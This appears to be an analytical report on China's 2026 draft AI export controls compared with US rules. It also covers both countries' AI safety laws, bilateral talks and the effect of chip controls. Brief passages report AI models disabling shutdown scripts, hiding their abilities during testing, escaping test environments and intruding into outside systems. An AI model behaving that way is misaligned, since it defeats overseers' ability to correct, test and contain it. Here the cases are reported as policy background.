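Chinese law grades sensitive data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and "important data" is the grade below. The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data and require a licence to export models trained on important data. Both rules would apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

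The draft restricts any other large model that meets at least one of three thresholds. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists them as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

The first threshold is high for a Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run at the threshold would be 27 times larger, and the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would need about four years for it. The parameter threshold is much easier to reach, because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A common approximation for training is

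operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the first threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its total size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Rong. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong puts it in the top ten.

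The ranking test will be the hardest to apply, since a model can be eighth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another. A model that falls out of the top ten may also stop being controlled even though its capabilities haven't changed, if it is below the other two thresholds. A government worried only about dangerous capabilities would have little reason to write the rule that way.

The entries on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, are more detailed. An agent is restricted if its planning, its coordination with other agents or its use of tools reaches a set level:

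| Ability | Level in the draft, as Rong reports it |
|---|---|
| Planning | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, divided with 80% accuracy, with 90% of subtasks succeeding |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools, chosen with 90% accuracy, with 90% success when combining three or more |

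These levels are modest for late 2026. If the 90% success rate applies to each subtask separately, an agent that never corrected its mistakes would complete a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The draft would then restrict the planning technology of an agent that usually failed at long tasks. Separate conditions cover agents that make decisions in changing situations within 200 milliseconds and beat 90% of people at standard games. Rong thinks this could include the decision-making software that Tencent and NetEase developed for video games, though not the games themselves.

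The draft moves an AI agent from the restricted category to the prohibited one if it is designed mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. It also prohibits exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

The computing entries cover know-how for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips: fast links between chips, recovery from faults during training, traffic scheduling, and combining different kinds of chip. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete data centre of that size, including its design and software, to a Gulf state. The chip entries cover designs for AI processors, flash memory and working memory. Rong reports that they apply to fairly ordinary technology, such as processes at 14 nanometres or below, and so would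 cover the designs of Huawei, Cambricon and CXMT.

The draft does not cover most finished products, though it covers key solar manufacturing equipment that embodies a listed technology. Huawei could sell an Ascend chip to a Malaysian data centre without a catalogue licence, but not the chip's design.

### What companies could still do abroad

Most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no difference. In answers published with the draft, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A developer in Brazil who sends questions to a Chinese model through an application programming interface (API) receives only answers. MOFCOM therefore excludes APIs, apps, websites and software sold as an online service from the controls. It also excludes small versions of a model that run on a user's own device.

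Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. A Chinese company that owns the cloud service there could get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM describes as permission granted more or less on filing. Automatic licences would also cover data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, the sending of chip designs to foreign factories, and joint research using foreign resources. A Chinese company that installed its closed model in someone else's data centre might need an ordinary licence.

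This matters because Chinese laboratories may respond to the American rule on rented computing by training at home and serving users from abroad, as SemiAnalysis predicts. They would then have to move weights out of China. For a restricted closed model, China's draft controls would make this easiest at sites that Chinese companies own, but since 2023 American law has required a licence to send advanced chips to those sites.

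The draft favours open models in two ways. The catalogue excludes technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. A company about to publish a restricted model for the first time would use an automatic licence. The first provision exempts Kimi K3 and V4 Pro, whose weights are already available, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed.

Beijing would thus learn of an important open release before it happened, and could legally stop it. Nothing in MOFCOM's explanation suggests that it plans to refuse such licences. But even if officials grant them automatically at first, tightening an existing licence requirement later would be easier than introducing a new one.

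### Registration before the final rules

The export bans and licences will not apply until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but a duty to register began on the day of the draft. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register online before they export any of the 40 technologies, and includes transactions that had begun but were not yet complete. There are three main cases:

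- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad
- a change that puts the owner of technology in China, or whoever controls it, in foreign hands

MOFCOM can add cases by notice. Companies must identify the recipient and report the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. They also have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

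The third case goes beyond what the catalogue usually covers, which is technology that crosses a border. If an American company bought a Beijing start-up and left all its engineers and computers where they were, the parties would still have to register.

Registration has not stopped releases so far. By 23 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then published models or licensed them abroad, according to the state-linked commentator Yuyuan Tantian. The example helps Yuyuan Tantian, which wants to reassure foreign customers, but it also confirms that the duty to register covers open releases.

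The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final version by early December. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* records that MOFCOM opened the previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025, and the final version followed on 15 July. If this revision takes as long, the AI controls would take effect around the end of April 2027. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two Beijing lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply.

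### The American control on model weights

The American control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. BIS argued that adversaries could use such models to plan military operations, carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons of mass destruction.

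An exception would have let an American developer send its weights to companies from the 18 close partner countries. Most other exports would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights so that the control could apply to some models trained abroad on advanced chips covered by American law.

The entry did not apply to published weights. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and no open model had yet come near the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, had used fewer than 4 × 10²⁵ operations in training. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign government would gain little from stealing a weaker model than it could download.

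The Trump administration dropped the control on model weights when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, although most protests against the rule were about its limits on chips. The control's entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with other provisions, according to Morrison Foerster.

Washington has since shown that it can restrict a model without a general rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chan 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The restrictions, which were later lifted, went further than 4E091 or the Chinese draft in one respect, because they applied to people who used the models without possessing the weights.

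### The two controls compared

| | American control, 4E091 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights of closed models | Core technology of large models, agents, clusters and chip design |
| Threshold for models | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank; no minimum for models trained on sensitive state data |
| Open models | Exempt | Exempt once public; automatic licence for a new release |
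| Remote use | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reach | Exports from the United States and some weights produced abroad | Technology that leaves China; registration also covers foreign takeovers |
| Stated purpose | Keeping powerful models from adversaries | Preventing misuse and loss of control, and protecting national security |
| Position in early December 2026 | Repealed without ever being enforced | Draft, with registration in force |

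The 10²⁶ threshold is the best evidence that Chinese drafters borrowed from American law. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and BIS reused it in 4E091. The European Union chose 10²⁵ for its law. A Chinese official starting from the size of Chinese training runs would probably have picked a lower number too, since few if any Chinese models can have reached 10²⁶. But 10²⁶ is a round number, and American states were also using it by 2026, so it is weaker evidence than an odd figure like a TPP of 4,800 would be. It also doesn't indicate which American rule the drafters had in mind.

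The exemptions for open models and remote use look more like parallel regulation. Any government would find it pointless to license weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, and American export law had excluded most published information for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Both governments also want their companies to sell remote AI services abroad, which would be difficult if every foreign customer needed a licence.

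The rest of the draft has little in common with 4E091, which had no test based on training data, did not cover agents and did not depend on who owned the developer. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that Washington sorted countries by how much it trusted them, while Beijing regulates according to the technology. This is largely true of the draft's prohibitions and thresholds. But MOFCOM also promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, easier exports for joint projects and technology sharing. This preference for friendly countries is much milder than the American tiers.

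BIS had never enforced 4E091 when the Chinese draft appeared on 16 October, and exactly a month later it filed the rule that repealed it. Beijing was therefore not catching up with a control that Washington was using. MOFCOM's argument that all major economies control such technology to some degree is reasonable for chip design. It is less convincing for AI models, because the main foreign example was a rule that the US government had given up.

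### From recommendation algorithms to Manus

China was using its catalogue to keep AI technology at home before either rule existed. In August 2020 the Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its video app. Two weeks later, on 28 August, Beijing published the first revision of the catalogue in twelve years. The new entries included technology for recommending personalised content based on users' data, the technology behind TikTok's success. A buyer now needed Beijing's approval to get the algorithm.

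The American control lists had no such entry for China to copy, and BIS still considers the technology harmless enough to exempt from its rule on rented computing. The timing suggests that China added the entry in retaliation, or at least in self-defence. The entry also proved useful in the negotiations over TikTok's future, which the two governments settled in 2025. The algorithm was one of the main issues, and Chinese officials described the outcome as a licence to use it rather than a sale.

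Later revisions mostly protected industries that China already dominated. In December 2023 the ministries banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 they restricted methods of preparing battery cathode materials and removed three older entries, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). CSET's translation of the July 2025 catalogue interprets the battery entries as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in that technology.

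The Manus case is probably the immediate background to the AI draft. The founders of Manus developed a popular AI agent in China, released it in the spring of 2025, and moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, for $2–2.5 billion according to Rong. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries were investigating. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

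Beijing blocked the deal only after the company had left, its engineers had moved and Meta had agreed to buy it. Rong argues that the case pushed the government towards permanent rules. The timing is consistent with this, since officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, around the time of the Manus decision. If Manus's agent met the draft's thresholds, the new registration duty would have required the company to report the transfer of its technology to Singapore in 2025, months before Meta became involved. MOFCOM would also have learned of any later change of control over technology that remained in China.

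China's investment review is similar to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies and whose review led to one of the 2020 orders to sell TikTok. China's system is younger, so American practice may have influenced it. But that influence would have come through investment law, which is decades older than any control on model weights.

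Other measures cover companies and people. New State Council rules have governed Chinese investment abroad since 1 July 2026, and Rong sees them as a way to control where AI companies place their operations and shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These restrictions on staff, much like the instructions not to buy Nvidia's chips, have no published legal text.

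These cases give China a reason for its draft that doesn't depend on 4E091. Its AI companies had begun to produce things that foreigners wanted to buy, and the government had found that it could lose them if the companies moved abroad.

### Routine management, a lead to protect or a bargaining chip

MOFCOM's spokesperson called the draft a normal part of managing the technology trade and said it was not aimed at any country. Some evidence supports this. The ministries consulted companies for months, and the solar and biomedical entries have no obvious connection to the dispute over AI. The Japanese trade agency JETRO (2025), in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*, counts the July 2025 change as the fourth revision since the catalogue appeared in 2001.

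But three of those four revisions came after the middle of 2020, and the AI draft followed the last one by only fifteen months. An ordinary update would also be unlikely to require companies to register deals already under way. Revising the catalogue has become routine only because China now has much more technology that it wants to keep.

The safety argument also deserves some weight. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese concern that models like Anthropic's Mythos could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities fit that concern, but a 2-trillion-parameter threshold fits it less well, since a smaller model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a larger conversational one.

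Cui Fan, the trade-law professor who defended the rare-earth notices, gives a more commercial reason. He told Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). This describes the Manus case well. It also explains the solar entries, where the ministries would ban exports of technology for making perovskite cells, a newer and potentially more efficient type in which Chinese companies lead.

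In AI, though, China has no lead to protect. Its models trail the American ones by months, and its chip designers are further behind. Nvidia does not need Cambricon's designs, so the chip entries make more sense as protection against third parties, such as a foreign investor who sets up a joint venture to acquire a whole design team. For models, the aim may be to stop American companies from extending their lead with Chinese talent and methods.

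Rong also sees the list as a bargaining chip that puts China on an equal footing in international negotiations over AI. The draft came a few weeks after Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI and a month before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. A draft is useful for bargaining because the ministries can tighten or loosen it without withdrawing a law. But there is no public sign that Beijing has offered to trade it, and the concessions Beijing renewed in November concerned minerals and listed companies.

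For now, the draft would gain China much less than the rare-earth rules did. It exempts open models and online services, so it would mainly stop American companies from buying Chinese start-ups or unpublished technology.

Its value would rise if Beijing narrowed the exemptions. Many foreign companies build their products on open Chinese models, and although nobody can take back the versions they already have, they depend on Chinese laboratories for better ones. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Z.AI about whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft did not go that far, but MOFCOM would only have to stop granting the licences automatically to limit foreign access to new open models.

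## AI safety law in the two countries

The export catalogue governs what Chinese companies may send abroad. China's rules on the AI they may offer at home are older and much stricter, and most predate any comparable American rule.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect | |
| January 2023 | Rules on synthetic media take effect | |
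| August 2023 | Rules on generative AI take effect | |
| October 2023 | | President Biden's executive order on AI |
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework, not binding | |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes the order |
| September 2025 | Labelling rules take effect | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law takes effect | SB 53 takes effect |
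| July 2026 | Rules on AI companions take effect | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |

### Who could have copied whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on most of the Chinese rules. The first set made companies such as ByteDance register their recommendation algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations. The generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. According to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, they were China's first specific regulation of such services. The United States then had no national rule of this kind for China to copy. Biden's order, issued eleven weeks after the Chinese rules took effect, made developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share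 the results of their safety tests.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment finds in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that China's early AI rules had mostly domestic origins. In 2017, the Communist Party's newspaper attacked ByteDance's news app for letting an algorithm choose what people read. A 2020 magazine article on delivery drivers led to a clause protecting workers managed by algorithms. The worry about fake videos was more international, and California passed laws against some of them in 2019.

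China's synthetic media rules already used both visible labels that people can read and hidden ones that software can detect in January 2023, so China did not take the idea from California's AI Transparency Act. California's governor signed that act on 19 September 2024, five days after the CAC published its draft labelling rules, and both call for the same two kinds of label.

AI companions are a better candidate. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break, and to have a procedure for suicidal users. The CAC's draft on the same subject, which Chambers, a legal guide, dates to 27 December, had a reminder after two hours and required a human to take over if a user became suicidal. The order and the ten-week gap are consistent with borrowing. Still, China has limited children's hours of online gaming since 2019,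 and Chinese officials would not have needed California to suggest a timer. The final version, in April 2026, replaced the human takeover with a looser duty to intervene and banned virtual partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. (The newsletter comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing research firm.)

### One chatbot under both systems

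A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the public in China must first test the model against a national standard that lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can run its own tests. The company can launch the chatbot only after the filing is accepted. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services.

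In California the same company could launch without telling anyone. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model itself, or a model escaping its developer's control. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but they don't have to wait for approval before releasing it.

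| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Generative AI services open to the public, with filing for those that could sway opinion; no minimum size | In the three states, mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Approval before release | Safety assessment and filing | None |
| Published safety frameworks | Not required of companies | Required by all three states |
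| Incident reporting | Within four hours for serious network incidents, one hour for critical infrastructure | California 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Optional | Illinois, every year from 2028 |
| Labelling | Visible and hidden labels, nationwide | No national rule; California's act covers large providers |
| Content | Broad political and social limits | Few limits, such as on sexual images published without consent |

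The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the terms of New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. China's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than those in any of these laws, but they come from general cybersecurity rules, which would cover a hacked server but probably not a model that deceived its testers without harming a network.

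If a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, the CAC could stop its public launch under existing law, as the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests. But the CAC designed its tests mainly to check what models say. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes Chinese models that refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan, which is roughly what the filing process rewards. An early version of the testing standard listed long-term risks such as self-replication for providers to watch for, but included no test for them.

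China's main rule, the generative AI measures, also exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A model that escaped during training, the danger that worries many safety researchers most, would therefore not have gone through the filing. California's law covers this stage by making large developers send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New Chinese ethics rules from April 2026 partly fill the gap by requiring companies to have a committee review AI projects before they start.

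The United States has no general federal AI safety law. Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 that began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as voluntary, contested and incomplete. In December 2025, he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Chinese enforcement has so far concentrated on labelling. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to the labelling rules and to new sector-specific rules.

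### A framework instead of a law

Chinese officials have addressed catastrophic risks mostly in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 issues it under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024. The first version listed as possible a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The second added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

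TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves from future scenarios to reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework grades risk by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. It also calls for research into common norms on catastrophic risk, and it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk on the grounds that they threaten supplies of chips, software and tools.

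Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a standard to hold companies to (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The framework may also preview later rules, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted of the second version. In May 2026, for example, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers of AI agents should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

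In 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work on a general AI law (DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023)). The plans for 2025 replaced this commitment with vaguer wording about AI's healthy development. In May 2026, the State Council again promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The government has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature passed no AI law at its session in early November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

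Three groups of scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. The newest, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is 13 pages of principles, with the details left to later regulations. That month, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for a unified law, which would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

### Where American ideas appear in Chinese texts

The compute threshold is the most specific American idea to have reached Chinese domestic policy. TC260's first framework, published just over ten months after Biden's order, proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity but gave no number. The scholars' draft in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) would class foundation models above an unspecified level of computing power, parameters or use as "critical AI" with extra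 duties. The European Union was writing a compute threshold into its AI Act during the same months, so either text could have followed the European example. No Chinese regulation in force applies a compute threshold domestically. Copying the 10²⁶ figure would have been of little use to the CAC, since few if any Chinese models have reached it.

The two countries' frontier-risk categories have a shared source in the Bletchley Declaration, which both signed in November 2023. It named cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control among the dangers of the most capable models. Much of the later Chinese wording could come from the declaration, or from researchers who read the same papers. TC260 attributes the incidents in its box to "industry" reports, and one incident closely matches the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model repository Hugging Face, so China is learning here more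 from American accidents than from American law.

The scholars' drafts also draw partly on European law. Like the EU, the Nanjing group divides AI into prohibited uses and high-risk activities, and its list of high-risk fields, from education and employment to the courts, is close to the European one. AI Safety in China reported that a 2025 revision of another draft added protection for whistleblowers. California's legislature had passed such protection in 2024, in a bill the governor vetoed, but these provisions are too common to prove a connection.

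Chinese legal scholars mostly trace their country's AI rules to domestic sources. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University write that China's methods come from its regulation of social media, online gaming and e-commerce. They recommend writing rules for particular sectors first and a general law later. The filing system did visibly grow out of the 2022 algorithm registry, though scholars writing for a national audience have some reason to play down foreign influence.

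China has imitated other countries more in its AI safety institutions than in its laws. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to those institutes (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by a few well-connected people, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who took part in the international debate while the government's interest grew.

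### What Chinese companies have promised

Voluntary commitments spread to China in a similar way. Seven American companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI), made more detailed commitments, including a promise to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments on testing, transparency and security. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared these with the Seoul text in early 2025 and found considerable overlap.

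In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek signed the first round of domestic commitments but not the second. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better, publishing a risk framework and test results that drew on foreign practice.

Some companies have become more careful since then. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for autumn 2026 report a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These steps came after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a British testing environment in August. Chinese laboratories may have been imitating Anthropic, or they may have met the same problem once their models became capable enough.

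### Would China follow American limits or exploit them?

American debates about regulating frontier AI often depend on predictions of how China would respond. Some people predict that China would adopt similar limits if the United States did, and others that it would use American restraint to catch up. The second prediction has already influenced policy. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the Trump administration at first opposed restrictions on frontier laboratories because of competition with China.

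Nobody has been able to test either one. The US federal government has never imposed a binding limit on how powerful a model may be, and the state laws mostly require disclosure, which barely slows a large laboratory.

Those who expect China to follow can point to its leaders' stated fears about AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 wrote about AI seeking power before any American state had a frontier safety law. The history of China's planned AI law also loosely supports their view. The law slipped down the agenda in 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, and returned in May 2026, a month after Mythos changed attitudes in Washington. But DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave Beijing its own reason to be lenient with developers that year. Chinese regulators also went ahead with mandatory labelling two months after the revocation,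 which doesn't suggest that they follow Washington's lead.

Other evidence, however, shows that Beijing values growth. TC260's framework makes innovation the "first priority", and the scholars in China Daily want legislators to begin by removing obstacles to AI development. One large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger remote (AI Safety in China). The China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing, argues that China's leaders see AI primarily as a way to raise the country's standing. This evidence doesn't show what Beijing would do if its main rival slowed down, and the same government makes hundreds of companies wait for approval that no American company needs.

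The Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls for slower AI development as a Cold War tactic, according to The Straits Times. This reaction is hard to interpret, because a government hoping to exploit American restraint might have welcomed the calls. Chinese commentators seem to have suspected a plan to hold China back, which is understandable given that Anthropic's chief executive has also argued for tighter chip controls.

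Whether China would copy American limits on AI probably depends on the kind of limit. China might well adopt American rules on testing before release and incident reporting, because they place little burden on a laboratory that is behind and give the Cyberspace Administration of China more control. A cap on training would be much harder for Beijing to accept while Chinese models trail American ones, because it could keep them behind.

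### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to begin direct talks on AI (Fudan University). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and then the dialogue stopped for two years.

| Place and date | Commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
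| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry announcement and American officials' remarks |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue itself and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in all military decisions that use AI | An American official's spoken account |

The nuclear commitment is short and has no means of verification. It was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

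The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government published its own text instead, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two match closely, but the White House text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council's uses AI, and it promises the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese text promises it "in" November. Neither passage defines an AI incident. This will matter because a laboratory whose agents break into a foreign company's servers may not want its government to report the break-in.

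The Shenzhen commitment is broader but less well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the commitment. China's account had only the more general phrase about human control that Xi had used in July. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Taken literally, it would rule out an AI system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, a restriction neither military is likely to accept.

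### Chip controls and the talks

Chinese officials spent part of the 2024 Geneva meeting protesting against American restrictions on their AI industry. TC260 has since put export controls on its list of AI safety risks, so Chinese negotiators can raise them in any discussion of safety. The controls have made the talks harder in this way, but they don't alone explain the two-year break, because an American election and a trade war fell in the same period.

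Chris McGuire, the analyst who estimated Huawei's output, takes the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on safety and considers maximum pressure through export controls the only way to change its mind. Bessent took a milder position in May, saying the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East interprets this as making cooperation conditional on that lead.

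So far there is little sign that chip controls give the United States leverage over China on AI safety. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) found that the controls were notably absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing had become less anxious for relief. Beijing is turning away H200 chips, so it will not offer much for the right to buy them. It might offer more for high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines, but neither side has publicly linked those to a safety commitment.

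The controls haven't prevented talks either. BIS filed its rule on rented computing days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two presidents still discussed AI there. That was easier because the commitments so far require almost nothing of either side. A limit on training would be harder to agree on, since each government would want to inspect the other's data centres, and Beijing would have to show Washington how many restricted chips it has and where they came from.

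## When a chip control changes the competitive position

The United States restricts chips mainly to keep Chinese AI behind its own. A control can do that only from when it starts to constrain Chinese companies until they get around it or find a substitute. The value of the resulting lead depends on how fast AI advances during that time.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A laboratory can improve its models by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives its effective compute. If two laboratories' effective compute grows at the same rate, the smaller one reaches the larger one's present level after

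lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an American laboratory has five times the effective compute of a Chinese one, and both grow fifteenfold a year. The Chinese laboratory gets to where its rival is today when 15ᵗ = 5, so t = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. If both grew only fourfold a year, the lag would be 1.61 ÷ 1.39 = 1.16 years, or about fourteen months. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that the same advantage in chips buys less time when AI advances faster.

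Fifteenfold growth a year is close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency gives fifteenfold growth.

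That pace may not last. The top laboratories have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and they can't do so indefinitely. The computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the laboratories slowed to that rate, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold.

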